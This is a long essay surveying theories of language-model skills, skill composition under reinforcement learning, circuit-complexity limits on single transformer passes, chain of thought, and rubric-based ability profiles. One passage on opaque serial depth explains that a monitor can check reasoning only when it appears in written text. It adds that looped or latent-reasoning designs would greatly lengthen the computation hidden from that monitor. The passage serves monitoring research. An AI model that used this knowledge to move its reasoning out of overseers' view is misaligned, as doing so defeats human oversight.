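They took the smallest Pythia model, which has about 19 million parameters, and 10,000 tokens that it had predicted with a probability above 90%. They measured the angle between the gradients for every pair of tokens and used a clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups. Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a sequence, such as a numbered list. Most groups contained instances of a single token that the model predicted for one recognisable reason. In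 a model trained on children's stories, the groups included "time" after "Once upon a", a comma after phrases such as "One day", and the quotation mark that opens a speech.

None of these looks like a broad ability, or even one of CHC's narrow ones. The method also doesn't depend on differences within a population, because gradients can reveal a skill in a single model even if every other model has it.

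The groups depend on choices the researchers made. They used 400 clusters, a number the theory doesn't determine. They also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text, partly because such tokens are very common and partly because the method had trouble grouping them. A method that misses a skill as basic as copying may miss other skills too.

The theory predicts that the sizes of the groups follow the same power law as the skills, with a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot. Michaud and colleagues measured about −1.24, which they consider within the margin of error of 0.2 or more. But when they applied the method to the task with 500 known subtasks, it gave a slope of −1.1 instead of the true −1.4, so the test is so imprecise that it could hardly have contradicted the theory.

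### Combining skills

Understanding a sentence usually takes several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a well-known example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader has to work out who "they" are, understand "because", and know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen dislike violence.

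Arora and Goyal imagine a graph that links each piece of text to the k skills needed to understand it. They assume that each piece's skills are chosen at random. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about the pieces that require that skill. Competence can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, whereas Michaud and colleagues treat a skill as either learned or not.

As a model grows, its loss falls and it misunderstands fewer pieces of text. Arora and Goyal prove that its competence must then rise on most skills, whichever pieces it still misunderstands, though it may not improve on a few skills. This follows because there are far more pieces than skills and the links between them are random. In almost every graph of these links, no small set of pieces relies heavily on a large fraction of the skills.

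The result for combinations of skills comes from joining pieces of text in pairs. A model that makes errors on 5% of single pieces makes errors on at most 10% of the pairs. Each pair needs 2k skills, which we can treat as k random pairs of skills. The proof for single skills at a 10% error rate therefore applies to pairs of skills when the error rate on single pieces is 5%. Making a model about ten times larger roughly halves its excess loss, so a model that handles single skills should handle pairs equally well after a tenfold increase in size, and sets of four after another.

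Models must then be able to handle combinations they have never seen. If there are 10,000 skills and a model masters single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, it should manage most sets of eight after 10 trillion. There are about 10³² ways to pick eight skills in order, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

The proof depends on the assumption that skills are mixed randomly, and it holds only for text like the training text, in which skills already appear in combination. Arora and Goyal don't define what it means to combine skills, which they consider an advantage, but as a result their theory can't explain how a model does it.

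*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) directly tests whether a model can combine skills. It uses 101 language skills that have an entry or listing in Wikipedia, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The tester picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model has to write two or three sentences on the topic that illustrate every skill. A language model then grades the answer, and people check some of the grades. When k is 5, there are about 79 million possible sets of skills and 7.9 billion combinations of skill set and topic.

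Most 2023 models struggled to combine even three skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five, and Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of its successes at that level combined skills and topic in a way that had not occurred in its training data. They based this estimate on word frequencies because outsiders can't search that data. GPT-4 was also one of the two graders. Still, the results fit the idea that models learn common skills first, since the test became much harder for most models when the researchers removed the 17 skills that appear most often in web text.

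### Whether training teaches models to combine skills

Reinforcement learning (RL) has a model attempt problems many times and adjusts it so that successful attempts become more likely. Several recent experiments test whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of characters, so that it couldn't have seen the problems before. They then used RL to train it on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve pairs it had not practised. Its accuracy on chains of three functions rose from near zero to about 30%, and on chains of four to about 15%. Training the model to predict the text of correct solutions did not produce these gains, and according to Yuan and colleagues, neither did RL on single functions.

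*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of practice more systematically. Its tasks involve data structures, which are ways programs organise information. One version of a model practised single steps, such as inserting 4 at position 2 in the list 1, 2, 3. Another practised sequences, such as inserting 4 at position 2, deleting the item at position 0, and then inserting 5 at position 1. Practice on sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved it on single steps. Practice on single steps helped little with sequences, and even less when the model had to switch between inserting and deleting. These results held for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

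The gap was widest on tasks in which the model works on several branches and then merges the results. All versions of the model did single steps almost perfectly, but on the whole task, the accuracy of the version that had practised single steps fell to near zero as problems grew longer. Small slips don't seem enough to explain this, since a model that got each step right 99% of the time, independently, would complete sixty steps without an error 55% of the time. He and colleagues attribute the failure partly to accumulated slips and partly to the intermediate results, which can look unlike anything the model met in practising single steps.

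Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model needs to see combinations of skills before RL starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems. When their earlier training included worked examples of two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without such examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the individual parts. *Select and Improve* describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

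The disagreement may arise from differences in how often a model succeeds before RL begins, because RL can only strengthen attempts that sometimes work. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models that went straight to RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Models that first trained on examples of combination reached about 40% before RL and about 50% after it, with half as many training tokens. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, on which a model is more likely to succeed by chance.

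Training on combinations also helps with mathematics and other ordinary problems that have checkable answers. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that a model has to solve one to get to the next. The table shows accuracy on chains of three, with and without RL on chains of two.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | RL on single problems | RL including chains of two |
|---|---|---|
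| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% |
| 14 | 70% | 80% |
| 30 | 58% | 78% |

The smaller models gained the most. With single problems alone, the 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one, so size doesn't guarantee that a model can combine what it has learned.

Models that learn two skills separately can't always combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports much better results for computer code, and suggests this is because combining programming skills can be a matter of merging two pieces of a program, while combining mathematical skills may require a new line of argument. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) finds that the arrangement of steps also matters. Its models had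 to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers, and they learned solutions that split the work evenly before they learned long, lopsided ones.

So a model that has two skills may be unable to use them together. Some researchers therefore count ways of combining skills as skills too. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) adds ten "routing mechanisms", which determine what each function receives as input, to a list of 24 string functions. Such failures are consistent with Arora and Goyal's theory, because it assumes that training text calls for several skills at once. A model would therefore practise combining skills throughout training, and He and colleagues find that this kind of practice is what works.

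### A general factor without a general ability

Michaud and colleagues don't discuss factor analysis, but their model has an implication for it. Suppose a vocabulary test and a logic test have no skills in common. The vocabulary test needs skills ranging from the 10th to the 10,000th most used, and the logic test needs skills from the 100th to the 100,000th, with both sets spread evenly over each power of ten.

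| Skills the model has learned | Vocabulary score | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 67% |

The two scores correlate perfectly across these three models. A factor analyst who tested many such models would find a positive manifold and a strong general factor, but that factor would only measure how far each model has got down the list. The tests correlate because every model learns its skills in nearly the same order, whereas in Thomson's model they correlate because they draw on the same elements.

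Each model also has an uneven profile, doing better at vocabulary than at logic. Neither the factor nor the profile involves a verbal or reasoning ability. The profile depends on how often the training text requires each skill, which can differ greatly from how easy people find that skill.

Combining skills can make the unevenness greater. Suppose a model has learned 90% of the skills that two tests draw on. If each question on the first test needs one skill, the model scores 90%. If each question on the second needs eight, and the model has no trouble combining them, it scores about 43%, because it needs all eight to answer correctly. With 99% of the skills, it scores 99% on the first test and about 92% on the second. Judging by the second test, the model would seem to have suddenly gained a reasoning ability, when it had only learned most of the skills it lacked.

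If all developers trained on the same text, models would differ only in how many skills they had learned. In practice developers choose different data, so their models learn skills in different orders. A company that trains heavily on agentic coding would produce models that are ahead on those tasks and perhaps behind on others, which is roughly what Epoch AI found in Claude models. Yu and colleagues report that several models derived from Meta's LLaMA 2 ranked far above the original on a public leaderboard but did worse than the largest LLaMA 2 model on Skill-Mix. They suspect that the developers had trained these models on material resembling the leaderboard's tests.

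This explanation accounts for most of what researchers have found across models, namely a large general factor and small, changeable factors that follow companies' priorities. Thomson's model and mutualism also account for the general factor, so the order of learning would be a sharper test. If larger models only add to what smaller ones know, a larger model should rarely fail a question that a smaller one in the same family gets right, after allowing for guessing. Models should also learn skills in order of how often the training text calls for them, rather than how difficult people consider them.

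Someone who favours human categories could argue that combining skills is itself a broad ability, close to fluid reasoning. The best evidence for this is Yuan and colleagues' finding that a model that learned to combine skills on one task could also do so on a different task without more practice at combining, provided it already had the separate skills. But the failures in *OMEGA* and models' difficulty with merging branches suggest several narrower capacities. To decide between these views, researchers would need to test whether RL on one kind of combination improves many unrelated kinds at once.

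### Gradual learning and overlapping skills

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They looked at how the loss on individual tokens changed across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens it dropped sharply at one size, as their theory implies when a prediction needs a single skill. For most it fell at several sizes. They can explain this if most predictions use many skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

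Sudden changes do occur. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several, including the appearance of attention heads that copy earlier patterns, which coincides with a jump in the model's ability to learn from examples in its input. It also mentions work that grouped training examples and found breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden.

But performance can jump even when learning is gradual. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually developed internal features useful for a task while still performing poorly on it, then suddenly mastered it. *Position* (2025) describes a simplified network that learns each skill along an S-shaped curve, so a skill that seems to appear all at once may only be at the steep part of its curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) offers a rival theory in which networks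 learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

The measured exponents don't settle whether abilities are made up of discrete skills. If rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn, the loss should fall as a power of the number of training steps, with exponent α / (α + 1). On the task with 500 subtasks, this predicts 0.29, and Michaud and colleagues measured 0.45. For the Pythia models, it predicts about 0.08, and they measured between 0.04 and 0.06. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates this exponent, and proposes alternatives that still treat skills as discrete.

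Skills also depend on one another. Michaud and colleagues treat them as independent, though they suggest that a hierarchy might be more realistic. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) builds such a hierarchy. In its theory, a model learns a skill only after learning its simpler prerequisites. A skill that is common in the training text might then be learned late because its prerequisites are rare, so frequency alone would not determine the order of learning.

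Skills also do not seem to occupy separate parts of a network. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) examines whether one could make a narrow system by deleting a general model's unwanted skills. This is difficult because a network spreads each skill over many components, so deleting a component damages more than one skill. Han and colleagues similarly found that ablating larger sets of neurons affected all four of their domains.

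Most of these objections leave the explanation of the general factor intact. It requires models to improve on nearly everything as they grow, in much the same order, and that improvement could be gradual. Arora and Goyal reach a similar conclusion without relying on discrete skills. The objections are more serious for the idea that a model is a collection of separate units that someone could find and name. If that idea is wrong, learned skills support claims about mechanism no better than human abilities do.

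### Whether a list of thousands of skills could be a taxonomy

Even if such units exist, a list of them might have to be extremely long. The formula for excess loss also gives the share of use that a list of the n most useful skills would miss. The table shows this share for α = 0.083, from the loss of the Pythia models, and for α = 0.24, from the sizes of the gradient clusters. Both cases assume that each prediction uses one skill.

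| Skills on the list | Share missed if α = 0.083 | Share missed if α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 3% |

These figures are rough because we don't know α well enough, but a list of a few thousand entries would probably leave out much of what a model does. The ten components of the AGI definition cover more because each is so broad.

Nobody has such a list for a large model. Michaud and colleagues applied their method only to two small ones, because it needs far more computation as the number of parameters and samples grows. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers can find quanta only after the fact, and that many don't correspond to skills a person could interpret. The list would also have to stay the same from one model to another. Michaud and colleagues assume that larger models keep the skills of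 smaller ones, but many of the groups they found in the model trained on children's stories were stock phrases from that dataset.

A tester wants a short set of scores that predicts how a model will do on new tasks. To make that prediction from a list of skills, the tester would have to know which skills a new task needs, and working that out is often as hard as solving the task. A list could still help with forecasting, because a developer who knew how often the training text calls for a skill could use the theory to estimate how large a model must be to learn it.

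Grouping the skills would make the list shorter, but the theory gives no rule for grouping them. Someone could group them by subject, by the human ability they most resemble, or by how often they are needed for prediction. He and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting tasks instead of skills. Their three levels are chains that repeat one skill, chains that switch between skills, and tasks whose branches have to merge. A tester can assign a task to a level without listing everything the model knows, and the levels separate tasks that models handle well from tasks they fail even when each step is easy. The levels don't cover a separate limit on how many steps a model can take in one pass before it has to write something down.

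## Sorting tasks by how many steps must be done in sequence

A transformer computes each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. If a question needs more sequential steps than those layers can carry out, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies limits of this kind. It offers a way to sort tasks that does not depend on differences between people. Tasks can be sorted by serial depth, the number of steps a solver must take one after another, however many others it takes in parallel.

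### Adding and squaring

Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. A clerk working alone does them one at a time. With 512 clerks, each can add a different pair, which leaves 512 sums. Then 256 clerks add those in pairs, and after ten rounds in total one number remains. The clerks have done 1,023 additions between them, but the serial depth is only 10. Doubling the length of the list adds one round.

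Another task is to square a number, divide the result by a fixed number N, keep the remainder, and repeat the process with that remainder. Starting from 2 with N = 253, the first six results are 4, 16, 3 (because 256 is three more than 253), 9, 81 and 236. Extra clerks can share the work of one multiplication, but nobody can begin the tenth squaring until the ninth is finished. A chain of 1,023 squarings therefore seems to need at least 1,023 rounds, about a hundred times as many as the sum.

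Cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method is faster than doing the squarings in turn, provided that N meets certain conditions, such as being the product of two suitable primes (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*), but nobody has proved it. The conditions matter because a small N allows a shortcut. With N = 253, a clerk could tabulate where each of the 253 possible remainders leads after one squaring, use that table to make one for two squarings, then four, and reach 1,024 squarings after ten doublings. If N has hundreds of digits, the table is too large to make.

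Both tasks are arithmetic, and a child who has learned long multiplication and division can do any single step of either. Under CHC, there is no reason to separate them, since both fall under quantitative knowledge.

### One pass through a transformer

The attention heads and neurons in a layer work on all positions in the text at once, but the next layer needs their results before it can start. A model with 60 layers applies 60 layers whether its input has ten tokens or 100,000, so a longer input allows more parallel work but no more sequential steps. This structure suits adding a list, because attention can sum over many positions in one layer, but not a long chain of squarings, where each squaring needs the result of the one before.

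Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input gets and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which switch on if at least a certain number of their inputs are on.

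A circuit of threshold gates can count the ones in a string of zeros and ones. For a string of 1,000 digits, the first layer can have 1,000 gates, where gate number k switches on if the string contains at least k ones. If there are 437 ones, gates 1 to 437 switch on and the rest stay off. A few more layers find the last gate that is on and write out its number. A string of a million digits needs more gates but no more layers. Adding a long list of larger numbers takes a more complicated circuit, but that problem is also in TC0.

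In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a threshold circuit can imitate any transformer with d layers if its depth is

3 + (9 + 2a)d,

where a is the depth of a circuit that adds up the numbers from all positions. Since a doesn't grow with the input, neither does the total. A transformer that answers in a single pass can therefore solve only problems in TC0. The theorem assumes log precision, which means that the number of bits in each of the model's internal numbers grows in proportion to log n for an input of n tokens. This is just enough to number the positions, since 1,024 positions need 10 bits and a million need 20.

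Li and colleagues note that the theorem also assumes that the model adds numbers exactly and rounds only at the end, whereas real computers round after every addition. Accounting for this with a fixed number of bits, they obtained a stricter limit, a class called AC0, which has no threshold gates. No AC0 circuit can tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones. So on a long enough list, a model with fixed precision would fail even at addition. On lists of practical length, however, 16-bit numbers behave much like log precision.

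### What writing steps down adds

Each token a model writes enters the bottom layer of its next pass, so a result that took all the layers to compute can be the starting point for another full set of layers. Chain of thought adds serial steps in this way, and two theorems quantify how much it adds.

Li and colleagues proved that by writing T tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Each token records the output of one gate. To write the next token, the model uses attention to look up the two earlier values that feed the next gate, and its neurons combine them. The proof allows the amount of numbers the model stores at each position to grow with the logarithm of the input length. It also allows a different model for each input length, with the circuit's plan built into the codes that mark each position.

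Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers with Turing machines, an abstract model of a computer that works one step at a time. For an input of n tokens and t written tokens, they showed that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The right side of the formula ignores factors that grow like a power of a logarithm. Each written token can therefore do the work of at least one machine step, and sometimes more, because it can draw on everything written before it.

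Both halves assume log precision, here proportional to log(n + t). The left half also assumes a somewhat idealised transformer, in which attention gives equal weight to every token it doesn't ignore, no position attends to itself, and a layer can normalise a chosen part of its input separately. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates both halves under similar assumptions.

Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the length of the chain matters a great deal:

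| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | at least every problem that a finite automaton can solve |
| Up to a fixed power of n | exactly those solvable in a time that is a fixed power of n |

A finite automaton reads its input once, one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. It can track a ball under five cups while somebody shuffles them.

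A very short chain adds little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. Ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 chains, so a circuit can compute the answer for all of them in parallel and keep the one from the chain the model would actually have written. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which about log n tokens would help. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) similarly argues that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a few tokens.

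The claim that serial problems lie outside TC0 is mostly unproven. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the larger classes that chain of thought reaches as "believed to be significantly more powerful than TC0". If that belief is wrong, a single pass could in principle do far more than theorists expect. Only the result for fixed precision needs no conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits can't tell whether an input has an odd or even number of 1s.

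### Experiments with and without written steps

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on addition modulo 7, repeated squaring, combining shuffles of five objects, and computing the output of a circuit. Some networks had to answer directly, while others learned to write the intermediate results first. A third group were given the intermediate results as extra training targets but couldn't read them back while answering, so they had the same information without the extra serial steps.

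In this third group, shallow networks did well at adding lists of moderate length. On shuffles, networks that couldn't write out their steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five objects. Repeated squaring was hard to learn without written steps, but a single layer was enough with them. Writing out steps also helped with addition, especially on long lists, so the tasks differed in how much it helped.

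Two details weaken this as a test of the theory. The moduli for repeated squaring were primes below 1,000, so the table of remainders would have worked and the task did not have to be done in sequence. Clerks can also combine shuffles in pairs, as they do numbers, so a list of 1,024 shuffles needs only ten rounds. Theorists expect the required number of rounds to keep growing with the list, unlike for addition, but a deep network should have had enough rounds for short lists. The networks may therefore have failed to learn a method they could have used.

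*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three existing language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and registered its predictions in advance. The models either had to answer almost immediately or could first write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of the largest, Qwen-2.5-32B, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), sorted by the number of calculations in the worked solution.

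| Calculations | Problems | Answering directly | Writing out the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row is based on only 14 problems, but the drop from 54% to 18% is based on hundreds. Across all three models, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K and a harder mathematics benchmark by 54 to 68 percentage points. On general knowledge (MMLU) and school science questions, it added between 0 and 4.6 points. The gain was about as large when Kurtulush used a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain it.

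Longer problems are harder for people too, so the decline in the direct answers is unsurprising. It is more telling that accuracy hardly declines when the model can write. Kurtulush concedes that writing also gives a model more computation in total, and that this design can't separate that effect from the effect of more sequential steps. High scores on the knowledge questions may partly come from having seen them in training, which would leave less room for writing to help. The results for writing short programs don't fit the theory well. Reasoning first raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 23.2 points and lowered the smallest model's by 28.7, which Kurtulush can't explain.

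Much larger models hit a similar limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a simple task in which each step required them to retrieve something and combine it with the result so far. Without chain of thought, none of several models, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters and Kimi K2 with about a trillion, could complete more than six steps in one turn. With chain of thought, they completed many more.

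When a model does write its steps, errors become the main limit. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules of three tasks fixed and varied only the number of steps, from 5 to 50. The model updates seven variables in the first task, rearranges a small grid in the second, and in the third works out what follows from alliances and rivalries added among ten agents. As with copied digits, if errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes N steps with probability pᴺ. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the variables task, the best estimate of p was 0.987, which predicts 52% at 50 steps, and the model scored 55%.

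On the alliance task, the same model scored 35% after five updates and 5% after ten, and the other four models got nothing right beyond five. The formula fits badly, since the estimated p of 0.863 predicts 48% and 23%. The number of updates is also a poor measure of serial depth for this task. If updates only add relationships, a solver can find everything that follows from them by checking chains of up to two links, then four, then eight, then sixteen, which takes four rounds for ten agents. The task probably has the least serial depth of the three, yet it was the hardest. Each update can affect any of 45 pairs of agents, so work per step may matter more.

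The five models that Chapra and colleagues tested are now old, and none was a specialised reasoning model. *seqBench* (2025), another benchmark with adjustable depth, also found that every model's success fell to nearly zero beyond a certain number of logical steps.

### How deep current models are

Researchers can also measure a model's depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat a model as one large circuit. Most of its gates combine two numbers, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, as it does for the clerks. Opaque serial depth is the longest path through this circuit between points that people can read, such as the written tokens. They introduced this measure because reasoning too long for one pass has to appear in the text, where a monitor can check it.

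For Google's Gemma 3 27B reading T tokens, they calculated a depth of at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T.

The computation takes 11,522 rounds for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for 131,072, so a text 128 times longer needs about 1% more rounds. Most of the rounds go into adding up numbers within the layers, so these figures don't count reasoning steps. They are upper limits, since a better-designed circuit might compute the same thing in fewer rounds.

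Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L(4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

L is the number of layers, d the length of the list of numbers that the model keeps for each position, and S the number of tokens. With 60 layers, a list of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling d adds only 240 rounds, while doubling L doubles the depth. Developers can therefore make models much larger without making them much deeper, and this is roughly what they have done. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in models with openly published parameters, and that none of those that reason in text has a depth above 17,000.

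Other designs could change this quickly. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back to itself instead of writing text. A hundred such steps would multiply its opaque depth by a hundred. Companies rarely publish the designs of their best models, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

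### What depth predicts that ability names do not

Serial depth predicts that a model answering immediately will fail on some mathematical tasks and not others. A long sum and a long chain of squarings may use the same number of operations, but a wide, shallow network should fail only on the chain, a difference that CHC does not predict.

Sorting tasks by depth, the number of steps that must be done in sequence, also groups tasks that CHC separates. Repeated squaring belongs with mathematics and planning with fluid reasoning, while following shuffled objects relies on working memory in people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size can't solve planning in a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. A model that has to answer at once should struggle with long versions of all three tasks,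 and writing out the steps should help with each.

A model's ability profile depends on whether the tester lets it write out its reasoning. Qwen-2.5-32B scored 39.9% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 93.8% when it reasoned in writing, so the same parameters produced both weak and strong results in mathematics. On MMLU, its score rose only from 82.0% to 84.4%. Reporting a score for each level of serial depth, with and without writing, would show the effect of writing, which a single mathematics score would hide.

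Depth might still not appear as a factor across models. If most models have similar numbers of layers, they will fail at similar points, and factor analysis will miss the limit because it detects only differences between models. Models may differ more in how well they use written steps, which could contribute to the divergence that Krakauer saw when reasoning models appeared. Depth mainly describes a limit inside each system, so it is more relevant to the mechanism claim than to the differences claim. It doesn't imply that any model has a separate part for serial work.

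None of these studies tested large language models on long sums and long chains of squarings with the same number of operations, so the clearest prediction remains untested at that scale.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. For inputs up to any fixed length, a circuit could store every answer in an enormous table, so complexity classes don't apply. Kurtulush's study, for example, used prompts far shorter than those covered by the theorem that inspired it. That theorem, by Chen, Peng and Wu, shows that a transformer with a given number of layers will fail at a certain serial task once the prompt is long enough. For the smallest model tested, the required length is about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, while the prompts in the study had hundreds or thousands.

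The theorems also mostly concern the worst case. A problem is outside TC0 if no TC0 circuit gets every input right, but a circuit that gets 99% of inputs right might be good enough in practice. *Ceiling of a Task* therefore considers tasks that are serial on a typical input, and concludes that a model limited to a fixed number of steps can do no better than guess on the most serial of them.

A network may also learn to compute less than its architecture allows. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) examines models that had to find a path through a graph in a single pass. Each model trained on problems of one fixed depth and received a learning signal only when it got the whole path right. The models learned to plan more steps ahead than earlier work had suggested, but far fewer than the 15 or more that even small networks can reach when training builds up from easier problems. A model's failure at seven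 steps is therefore weak evidence that its architecture cannot support seven.

Most everyday tasks don't belong to any known complexity class, because a class applies only to a precisely defined problem with inputs of every length. Kurtulush labels school mathematics "P-complete", meaning among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, but a word problem with at most eight calculations is not P-complete. Another language model, judging individual questions, agreed with Kurtulush's description of the underlying computation for 96% of the GSM8K questions and 1.5% of the science questions. Even a precise definition doesn't always settle which class a task belongs to. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) formalises the task of working out what a student has mastered from a tree of prerequisites,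 but leaves open whether the task is in TC0.

Sorting tasks by depth also leaves out what a model learned in training. Recalling the author of an obscure novel takes very few steps in sequence, but a model will fail if the author's name was not in its training data, however many layers it has.

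## Whether ability names describe what tasks require

Serial depth is a property of a task, regardless of who solves it. A defender of the human taxonomy can say that its ability names also describe tasks. On this view, "fluid reasoning" names a class of problems, and a model's level of fluid reasoning is how hard a problem in that class it can solve. Carroll, one of the taxonomy's founders, defined an ability by the tasks a person can perform, which supports this defence.

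Any vehicle needs a range of at least 300 miles to finish a 300-mile road with nowhere to refuel or recharge. A petrol car and a battery car work differently, and neither has a part called "range", but we can compare their ranges and predict which will reach the end. In the same way, a puzzle can require a lot of reasoning even if no model has a separate reasoning component and all models reason equally well. The evidence against the mechanism claim and the differences claim therefore doesn't count against this defence.

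The defence works only if a model that solves some problems in a class at one level of difficulty can usually solve others at that level, and nearly always easier ones, including problems it has never seen. Otherwise the ability name groups tasks that have nothing in common for the model, and we can't infer from its score on some of them how it would do on the rest.

Researchers who use ability names often claim more than that a system can manage tasks up to a certain difficulty. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, ask whether a system "possesses the capabilities that a task demands", and cite Carroll's book among the work on "the latent constructs that underpin everyday function". The ADeLe Team write of "underlying capabilities that drive their performance" in language models. But if an ability is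 only the level of difficulty a system can manage, it can't drive performance, just as a car's range doesn't move the car. A short range can explain why a car stopped, but finding out why the range was short requires looking at the tank or the battery. Researchers who define abilities this way have to drop the stronger claims or find separate evidence for them.

### From rubrics to an ability profile

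The best test of the defence is the ADeLe method, which Zhou and colleagues applied to 15 language models and 63 tasks in a March 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

They began by writing 18 rubrics. Each rates one kind of demand that a question makes, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), with three example tasks at every level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover qualities that can make any question harder, which are how unusual it is and its volume, meaning how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

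A question's level depends on how many people can answer it. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(d−1) should be able to answer a question at level d, which is one in a hundred at level 3. Formally, d is the smallest number for which a sample of 10^d people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer. (The paper has "highest", but the definition works only with "smallest".) If a share p of people can answer the question, the chance that a sample of n people includes one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when p is about 3/n. Between 0.3% and 3% of people should then be able to answer a level 3 question, consistent with the rule of thumb.

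For ADeLe's rubrics, Zhou and colleagues adapted an earlier list of 14 abilities drawn from research on people, animals and AI instead of using CHC, because they consider human categories such as working memory and processing speed "not very insightful for AI systems". ADeLe therefore tests whether ability names that people understand can describe tasks, but it doesn't test the CHC list.

In the second step, OpenAI's GPT-4o applied every rubric to each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per rubric, three people to a question, and settled large disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two raters who always differed by exactly one level would score about 0.83, so GPT-4o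 was typically within a level of the human ratings. However, one level represents a tenfold difference in how many people could answer the question.

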